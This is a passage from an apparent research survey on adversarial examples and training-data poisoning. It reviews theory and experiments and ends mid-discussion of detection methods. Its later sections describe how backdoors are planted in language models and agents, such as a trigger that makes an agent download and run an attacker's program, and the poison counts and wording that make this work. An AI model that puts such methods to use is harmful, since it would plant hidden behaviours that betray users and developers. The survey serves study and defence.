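In the simplest version, there are d training examples in d dimensions. Each example is a list of random, normally distributed numbers with its own label. Any two examples are at least about √(2d) apart, so if a classifier picks the nearest example, changing a training example by less than half that distance won't change its label. With d = 150,528, half the distance is about 274. This classifier is compared with a network without the zeroing step, which computes a weighted sum for each class that equals exactly 1 on that class's example and 0 on all the others.

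To meet that requirement and give 0 on the other d − 1 examples, the weights for a class have to be at right angles to all of them, which leaves a single possible direction. The network can respond only to the part of the example that lies along this direction. That part typically has a length of about 1, while the whole example has a length of about 388. An attacker can change the answer by cancelling that part and making a small adjustment to favour another class. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. They prove a similar result for a task with two classes and 2ᵈ examples, so the effect does not depend on having few examples.

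The paper's argument for ordinary nonlinear networks is less rigorous and relies on angles. Let L be the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class, and let θ be the angle between that direction and the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. Moving straight towards the other image changes the difference in scores at cos θ times the rate an attacker gets by following the gradient. If the gradient stays about the same length, the attacker needs to move only L·|cos θ| to get the same change as moving all the way to the other image. This distance is much shorter than L when the two directions are nearly perpendicular, which is the case in which the weights follow something other than the main difference between the classes.

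On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues tested only one network, Inception-ResNet-v2, on four photographs of English springer spaniels, each paired with the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. The cosines they list along the path between the paired photographs were all below 0.02 in absolute value. The attack needed a change of about 5.8, or 6 to 7 per cent of half the distance between the two photographs. The predictions from the angles ranged from 3.5 to 8 per cent, and one was too low by half, so the abstract's phrase "match remarkably well" is generous. For handwritten digits, they turned five 7s into 1s by erasing part of the stroke, and the attack needed a change of 25 to 82 per cent of half the distance between the two images.

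The measure of robustness used for the photographs is also questionable. It is half the distance to the nearest hound, which is the change a classifier would tolerate if it compared photographs pixel by pixel. Such a classifier is bad at recognising dogs, and nobody knows the best possible classifier for photographs. The theorem proves that a network can fit its examples perfectly and still be far more fragile than the task requires, but four spaniels are too little evidence to call this "the root cause" in all networks. Some independent support comes from *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, which finds that networks with certain kinds of compressible structure can develop a few highly sensitive directions that attackers can use.

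### What robustness costs

A robust classifier may exist and still be expensive to obtain. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's law of robustness, from 2021, concerns the number of weights. Suppose that a model with p weights fits n examples in d dimensions, and that it fits them so closely that it reproduces some of the random noise in their labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the steepest slope of the model, meaning the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is then at least

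√(nd/p)

About n weights can be enough to fit n training examples, but a smooth fit takes about nd, where d is the number of input values in each example. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so at 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, nd is about 190 billion. For a network the size of VGG-16, the formula gives a slope of about 37.

These figures are only a rough guide. The law assumes that the inputs have a concentration property like the one in the impossibility theorems, and if photographs really vary in far fewer than 150,528 directions, the smaller number should replace d. The law also only rules out smooth fits by networks with too few weights, and does not guarantee that a network with enough weights will be robust.

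Daniely also mentions that robust learning can require more data and more computation. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose examples form normally distributed clouds. A single example can be enough to learn to tell the clouds apart with high accuracy, but doing so robustly takes a number of examples that grows roughly as √d. One of the best CIFAR-10 defences used 300 million synthetic images, which is consistent with this result. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which a modest amount of data is enough to determine a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class can learn one. An ordinary, fragile classifier for the same task is easy to learn. The task is artificial, and it is unknown whether recognising road signs resembles it.

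### Robust classifiers in just as many dimensions

Most of these results include a robust classifier that works in the same number of dimensions as the fragile one. In the theorem of Gao and colleagues, the robust classifier is the rule that picks the nearest example. The tasks behind the data and computation results were constructed to have robust solutions. Goodfellow and colleagues already pointed out that deep networks can represent functions that resist attack, but ordinary training does not require them to.

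Increasing the input dimension need not make a classifier less robust. For example, images of 32 by 32 pixels can be enlarged to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block, which makes the dimension 49 times as high. A new classifier can average each block and pass the result to a robust classifier for the original images. An attacker who changes each pixel value by at most ε changes each average by at most ε, so the new classifier is exactly as robust as the original one.

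The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers every way of dividing images into classes, including a person's, so if photographs met its assumptions, changes too small to notice would alter what people see. The changes that fool networks generally don't alter what people see, which suggests that photographs don't meet those assumptions. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody can compute the gradient of a human visual system and use it to design an attack. But people's judgement also defines the correct label, and for reading road signs that is the standard a network has to meet.

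Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how networks differ from people. They altered many samples of random noise until a network classified each one as, for example, a cat with more than 90 per cent confidence, then estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied. The estimate for an undefended CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower estimates, down to about 250. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the images a network classifies as cats fill so much of the space that every image is close to one of them.

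The correlation is informative, but the measurement depends on the fragility it is meant to explain. If a tiny change can make the network classify any noise as a "cat", the resulting "cats" will vary in almost as many directions as the noise did. The high measured dimension may therefore be another sign of the fragility rather than an explanation for it.

Vardi and colleagues, whose work Gao and colleagues discuss, provide better evidence about the role of training. They proved that when two-layer networks are trained on examples nearly at right angles to each other, gradient methods settle on a fragile network even though a robust one exists for the same data. In this setting, the problem lies in which of the available solutions training selects. The proof covers only a small number of examples, and nobody has extended it to the deep networks that read road signs.

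## Do adversarial inputs come from what networks learn?

Training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists for the same data. Several researchers attribute this to what the network learns from its examples or how it stores what it learned. If they are right, developers could make networks more robust by changing the data or the architecture, whatever the dimension of the input.

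### Patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that networks are fragile because they learn real patterns in the data. Gradient descent uses any pattern that helps predict the label, including some too faint for a person to notice. An attacker can overwrite these faint patterns with changes that are just as faint.

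In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

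A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph is shifted half a brightness step in one direction for one class and in the opposite direction for the other, and also varies at random by about 50 steps. Nobody could see the difference between the classes. But a weighted sum can add up all the half steps, which come to about 75,000, while independent random variation adds up to only about 19,400. The sum therefore identifies the class more than 99.99 per cent of the time. An attacker can reverse the result by moving every number one step toward the other class.

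### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each training photograph a new class. In one version they drew it at random. In the other they shifted every class to another by a fixed rule, so that, say, all dogs became frogs.
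3. They altered each photograph slightly, until the network put it in the new class, and labelled it with that class. A person would still see a dog, but the label said "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

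| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The shifted labels are the harder test, because everything visible to a person in the training pictures points to the wrong answer. A network that learned only the visible shapes would label every dog in the test set a frog and score close to zero. The tiny alterations must have contained enough information about frogs for the new network to recognise real ones.

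Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that contained mostly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each original training image, they altered an unrelated photograph until it produced the same response in that network's last internal layer. A new network trained on the altered images, without any attacks during training, had considerable robust accuracy on normal photographs. When the features came from an ordinary network instead, the new network had almost none. Changing the data was therefore enough for ordinary training to produce a more robust network.

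A later theoretical paper, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), gives a reason why networks might mainly learn the fragile patterns. It proves that when robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense, ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust ones. Adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

### Replies to the experiment

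The new network might have learned from faint traces of visible patterns in the altered pictures. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this with a simple classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Trained on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, it scored 23.5 per cent on normal photographs, so robust features can explain some of the new network's 63.3 per cent. (Goh compares the 23.5 per cent with 88 per cent, but that is the result for Restricted ImageNet.) With the shifted labels, the classifier scored 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing, so this kind of leakage does not explain the new network's 43.7 per cent.

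Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial inputs that contain no useful pattern. The method looks for a small change that makes one network f answer with the wrong class t, while ten other networks fᵢ trained for the same task keep giving the right answer y. It does this by minimising

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

These attacks succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on the network f, but only 0.8 per cent of the time on a newly trained network, where ordinary PGD attacks succeeded 52.1 per cent of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new attacks, the resulting network learned to match visible shapes with the wrong labels, giving the shifted label for 75.9 per cent of normal photographs and the correct label for 2.5 per cent.

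Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted nearly all of its 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost any test image.

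*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that some adversarial inputs are bugs in this sense, but argues that fixing them would not be enough because useful non-robust features would remain. It also responds to Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network was merely copying the old one through the altered pictures. It replies that the experiment works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. If it copies features, those features must be useful on real photographs, or it would fail the test.

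The experiment shows that photographs contain faint useful patterns and that ordinary attacks alter them, but it does not measure how much less fragile a network would be if it ignored them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such patterns from those that do not, which it calls "adversarial bugs". The patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small patterns entangled with the ones people recognise, and that others are artefacts of a particular data set.

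### Features that share dimensions

The other main explanation is that features interfere with each other because of how networks store them. A layer with m units can hold at most m features at right angles to each other, but many more may be useful. The network can store the extra features in superposition, as overlapping directions, so activating one slightly changes the readings of others. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once.

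Take five features in two dimensions, with directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees, and the cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809. If x₁ to x₅ are the strengths of the features, the network's reading of the first is

x₁ + 0.309(x₂ + x₅) − 0.809(x₃ + x₄)

If only the second feature is active, with strength 1, the first reads 0.309 instead of 0. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias removes an error of that size. But an attacker can raise the two neighbours by ε and lower the other two by ε, which shifts the reading by

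(0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 + 0.809)ε ≈ 2.24ε

although the first feature itself has not changed. In five dimensions the features could be at right angles, and the same attack would shift the reading by zero.

If M features are spread evenly over m dimensions, an attacker limited to a change of a given total length can shift a reading by √(M/m) times that length. The factor is 1 without overlap and 1.58 in the pentagon. It grows slowly, reaching only 2.24 at five features per dimension. A large effect would need interference to build up over many layers.

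In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that stored features in this way. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

### Causal evidence in toy models, indirect evidence in real ones

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended these experiments and suggested that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial inputs. Its toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more of the features when each one is usually zero, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often the features were zero. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Superposition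 also fell when they used adversarial training to make the networks more robust, so in toy networks, changing either superposition or robustness affected the other.

Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, that were trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. To estimate superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct a model's internal activity from a few active features at a time. The activity of the more robust versions was easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could change robustness in ResNet18 but not superposition, so the evidence that superposition affects robustness comes from the toy networks.

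Activity can also be easier to rewrite for other reasons, for example because the network has learned fewer features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these confounders remain untested. Another measurement gave mixed results. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attackers exploit many overlapping features at once, but the single-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

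Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against the simple version of the theory. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the activity is spread among them. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity and N is the number of units in the layer, superposition is

e^H / N, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Five equally active features in two units give 2.5 features per unit. When networks had plenty of capacity for a simple task, adversarial training increased this ratio and made them more robust. With harder tasks or less capacity, the ratio fell. Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet result may be an example of the second case, so the two findings need not contradict each other. But if robustness can improve while superposition grows, the amount of superposition alone cannot determine how fragile a network is.

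*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. In toy networks with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, so fewer features had to share the same dimensions. The link is plausible, but the set-up nearly guarantees this result. The strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacker's budget is a tenth of the average length of the input. With a tenth of the features active, that budget is about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so no network could reconstruct the weak features under such an attack.

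### Interference and transfer

An attack transfers if it was designed for one network and also works on another. Attackers who practise on a substitute network rely on this. Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar photographs learn the same faint patterns. They trained five architectures on the pictures with shifted labels, and found that attacks designed for the original network succeeded most often on the architectures that learned most from these pictures. Nakkiran's attacks also fit this explanation, since they didn't transfer and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

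Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain transfer by the arrangement of features inside the network. They began with an artificial task. The network receives evidence for k classes, passes it through m dimensions and has to name the class with the most evidence. Let w_c be the direction that stands for class c. To turn an answer from class s into class t, the best attack changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to

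w_c · (w_t − w_s)

This number is generally not zero for classes unrelated to s or t if their directions overlap with the others. The attacks that PGD found closely matched this direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input. Robust accuracy was 11.1 per cent with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2 per cent with ten classes in five dimensions, so crowding mattered more than the number of classes.

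The arrangement of classes also affects what an attack does, even when the amount of crowding is the same. For example, two networks might each store three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points to (1, −1) instead, the same attack changes that evidence strongly.

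Stevinson and colleagues then varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together, which restricts how a network can arrange them. When the evidence was independent, networks with different random starting weights found different arrangements, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33 per cent transferred, and when the data determined the order of all the classes, 98 per cent did.

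For photographs, they trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps between classes in that layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car might also lower the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Repeated training runs produced similar arrangements of classes, but they did not report transfer rates for these networks. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy reached almost 100 per cent, but the arrangements were no longer similar between runs.

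Removing the interference in the narrow layer did not make the networks robust. Under attacks with a budget of 2 brightness steps, accuracy was 11.5 per cent when the layer had two dimensions and 13.8 per cent when it had ten, although accuracy without an attack rose from 57.6 to 89.1 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence that fragility is more than a lack of capacity. The figures also suggest that interference in the last layers shapes attacks on these networks but is not the main reason the attacks succeed. Earlier layers may still contain harmful interference. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

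### How many images count as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues, who counted the directions in which a network's "cats" can vary, look at the outcome of training and leave open how it comes about. They call the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class its perceptual manifold, and compute its dimension from the variance λ of sample images in each of the D independent directions:

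dimension = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

This gives D if the images vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one. The undefended CIFAR-10 network scored about 3,060 and real photographs about 10, and the gap is wider for larger images. A standard ImageNet network scored more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, and real photographs about 20. CLIP, a network that rates how well a caption fits an image, scored more than 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring images, also gave a large gap on CIFAR-10, with at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real photographs.

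More robust networks had lower dimensions, especially for certain classes. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent, the dimensions were 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. When Salvatore and colleagues turned noise into examples of these classes, people could recognise the animals. But robustness and dimension are only loosely related. A network that withstood attacks on 43 per cent of the test images had dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can be considerably robust while its dimension is still close to the maximum.

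One of the paper's controls supports the suspicion that a high dimension results from fragility rather than causing it. CLIP's dimension was about the same for a caption of random letters as for real captions, so the dimension seems to have little to do with any concept the network has learned.

Salvatore and colleagues also calculate how far a random point lies from a set of dimension d, assuming the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid. For images with 3,072 numbers, the squared distance falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d is 3,072. The smaller figure is still a distance of about 7, roughly four times the longest change that a budget of 8 brightness steps allows. The calculation supports the idea that larger sets lie closer to other points, but something else must explain why changes as small as those in real attacks fool networks.

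### Where the explanations disagree

The papers do not spell out all of the following predictions, and some of the entries are inferences from the explanations.

| | Non-robust features | Superposition | Large perceptual manifolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Attacks transfer if both networks use the same faint patterns | Attacks transfer if both networks arrange their features alike | No specific prediction |
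| Scale | Larger networks stay fragile while they use faint patterns | Larger networks become robust only if dimensions grow faster than stored features | Larger networks become robust only if the manifolds shrink |
| Compression into fewer dimensions | Helps if it removes faint patterns | Hurts if the number of features stays the same | No specific prediction |
| Adversarial training | The network stops using faint patterns | Harmful interference falls | The manifolds lose dimensions |

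These explanations are mostly compatible. The photographs may contain faint patterns, and a network may store them in overlapping directions and therefore accept a huge range of images as cats. Similar data could lead networks to learn both similar patterns and similar arrangements of them, which could explain why attacks transfer between networks. There is little evidence about how this changes with scale. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that superposition will persist in larger networks because the number of features worth storing grows along with capacity, but they have not tested this for attacks.

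The two explanations imply different results for a network that stores every feature at right angles to the others. If superposition is the primary cause, the network should be robust. If non-robust features are the primary cause, it should remain fragile, because a pattern of half a brightness step is easy to overwrite however the network stores it. The predictions reverse for a network that uses only robust features but packs them tightly. Neither explanation easily accounts for the fragility in Nakkiran's example with black and white images, where the task has one obvious robust feature and no apparent need for superposition. The fragility there came from fitting wrong labels.

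An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by training four versions of a large image classifier. Two would train on ordinary photographs and two on photographs with the non-robust features removed. Within each pair, one version would train normally and the other with a penalty on overlap between features. The researchers would then measure robust accuracy with adaptive attacks. If the penalty improves robust accuracy as much on ordinary photographs as on filtered ones, superposition is the better explanation. If only filtering improves it, the non-robust features in the data are the better explanation. The researchers could also train a fifth version to give low confidence to noise, without adversarial training. If its perceptual manifolds shrank but its robust accuracy did not improve, the size of the manifolds would be a symptom of the vulnerability rather than its cause.

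The penalty is the main obstacle, because Gorton and Lewis know of no method for controlling superposition in real networks. A penalized network might also drop its non-robust features, and then the experiment couldn't separate the two causes. Researchers could first run a test that needs no penalty. Ilyas and colleagues have published CIFAR-10 training images with mostly robust features, and ordinary training on them produces a fairly robust network. Researchers could measure interference in that network. If it were as high as in a fragile network of the same design, superposition could hardly be the primary cause of adversarial inputs.

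## Why do a few poisoned training examples work, and what can be guaranteed against them?

Training picks up any pattern that helps predict the labels, so an attacker who can add to the training data can plant their own. This often takes very few examples.

### How a backdoor forms

Gu and colleagues described the backdoor attack on neural networks in 2017 under the name BadNets. In an example from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), the trigger is a small red square and the attacker's label is "dog", so the trained network labels a horse with a red square on it as a dog.

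A simplified network shows why this works. Suppose the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of the ordinary features of a photograph, plus v·t, where t is 1 if the picture has a red square and 0 if it does not. Training starts with v at zero. With the loss −ln p, one pass through the data in batches of B photographs raises v by

(η/B) × Σ (1 − p), summed over the photographs with a red square

where η is the step size and p is the probability the network gives to "dog". Photographs without a square add nothing, because t is 0 for them. Until the network has learned the association, 1 − p is close to 1 for most of the poisoned photographs. A hundred of them then raise v by almost 100η/B, whether there are a thousand clean photographs or a million. Ordinary tests miss the change for the same reason, since v has no effect on a photograph without a square.

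The argument is only approximate because a real network has no weight reserved for red squares. Clean examples also change the weights that respond to the square, which can weaken the association.

Poison without a trigger harms ordinary performance, but a small share may do very little harm. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that if the loss is smooth around its minimum, a poisoned share ε of the training data moves the weights in proportion to ε but raises the loss on clean data only in proportion to ε². A tenth of the poison would then raise that loss by a hundredth as much. When they trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage scaled as a non-integer power of ε that changed with model size, so the smooth theory is incomplete.

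### The 250-document study

The best-known measurement of how much poison an attacker needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights and biases). In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens.

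Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

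The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. That many documents were enough to poison both models, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in other experiments. In one, poisoned examples taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they were added during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

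However, writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does limited harm, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned examples. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoors survive post-training, the later stages in which developers make a language model helpful and safe. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

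### Results since then

More complex behaviour seems to require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor that makes an agent (a language model that can operate other software) secretly call a tool. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

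Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack, in which an agent downloads and runs an attacker's program whenever a request contains a file path with the word "anthropic" in it. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token training text, using roughly 500,000 documents, and then post-trained the models on clean data only. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the requests. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent, falling to 1.4 per cent with only 2,500 poisoned documents. An attacker with 250 documents therefore can't expect to plant whatever behaviour they choose.

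The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Those that produced the 92.7 per cent success rate stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software update. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command, the success rate was 3.2 per cent. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on a set of standard benchmarks, averaging 58.5 per cent against 58.3.

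*Phantom Transfer* (2026) contradicts the rule that only the count matters. Its poison made a model mention Catholicism more often, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This may be because the attack has no trigger. When an attack uses a trigger, clean examples without it don't change the weight v in the simplified network. When the unwanted behaviour is supposed to appear everywhere, every clean example trains the model against it.

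It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable once post-training is over. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for poison placed in public discussions to make a model favour one of two names. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. This poison had no trigger, which might also explain the result, but in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor that had one. Nobody can yet predict from a description of a behaviour how many poisoned examples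 it takes to instil it or how long it will last.

### Why networks learn from so few examples

A network that ignored every pattern found in only a hundred training examples would be safer from poisoning but less accurate, because, as Khaddaj and colleagues point out, many features a network needs for good accuracy occur in only a few examples. A few photographs of a rare breed of dog can quickly improve accuracy on that breed, and the training procedure doesn't distinguish them from a few poisoned photographs with a red square.

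Khaddaj and colleagues argue that in general no method can make this distinction from the data alone. Two developers could hold identical files of labelled photographs, one because an attacker added pictures of cats with hats, and the other because the cats photographed happened to be wearing hats. A detector given only the file must return the same answer for both developers, so it is wrong for one of them. Building a better detector requires assumptions about what natural data look like or how attackers behave.

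They tested this by pasting hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and keeping the correct label, "cat". The trained network then tended to classify other things with hats as cats. Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image makes networks trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to classify it as "deer".

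The argument does not rule out using outside knowledge to detect poisoned examples. A person who sees a stop sign with a yellow note and the label "speed limit 100" knows the label is wrong because they know what stop signs mean. But people cannot check billions of documents this way, and the hat attack has no wrong label to find.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Inspecting training data is even less effective when the individual examples contain nothing suspicious. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

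They attribute the transfer to the teacher and student being copies of the same model. The teacher's trait is a small shift in its weights that slightly affects all its outputs, including the numbers. Gradient descent on those numbers moves the student's weights in a similar direction, so the student acquires the trait too. They found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

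In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer even when the teacher and student differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. In runs where the student's preference for the animal rose above that of every control model, the median rise was 0.8 percentage points for these pairs, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student were the same model. The effect is much weaker without a shared origin, but its presence counts against *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats the teacher as a kind of random network and concludes that transfer requires shared starting weights.

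Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. They found the effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate complexity and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also generally disappeared when the instructions placed before a question differed from those used in training. But Tang and colleagues transferred a preference by fine-tuning all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

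Researchers have not settled which feature of the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues that traces the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each one. Training on these lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another.

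In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) combined subliminal learning with a trigger and found that adding clean data can make poison more effective. They instructed a teacher model to answer everything in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same teacher model had generated without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, the student answered 72 per cent of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

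They explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task (feature 1) and the name Michael, so the student can attribute the German to either. A small version with made-up figures shows the effect. Let a be the weight on the task and b the weight on the name, and let the name be a fainter signal of strength 0.3. With k poisoned examples and n clean ones, training minimises

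k(1 − a − 0.3b)² + na² + λ(a² + b²)

where λ penalises large weights. For k = 1,000, λ = 10 and no clean examples, the name accounts for only 0.08 of the trait and the task for 0.91. The student has learned "German when continuing numbers", which doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. With very many clean examples a has to be close to zero, and the name's contribution rises to 0.9. With only 10 poisoned examples it stays at 0.08 however much clean data there is, which fits the finding that the attack needs a minimum amount of poison.

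This effect can occur without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8 per cent of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as a 7 when they had the patch. This rose to 60.5 per cent after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. A developer who tests a suspicious data set by training on it separately could therefore find no backdoor, then create one by mixing the data with clean examples.

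### Looking for poison inside the network

Developers can also train a network on all the data and examine how it processes each example internally. For every image labelled "dog", they record the activity of the last layer before the scores. Images the network recognises by a dog's shape should produce similar activity, while those it recognises by a red square may form a separate group. Activation clustering divides the images of a class into groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the activity of a class varies most and removes the images that lie furthest out along it.

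Suppose a share ε of the images in a class carries the trigger, and that the trigger shifts their activity by a distance D. If the activity of clean images has variance σ² in every direction, the variance along the shift is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)D²

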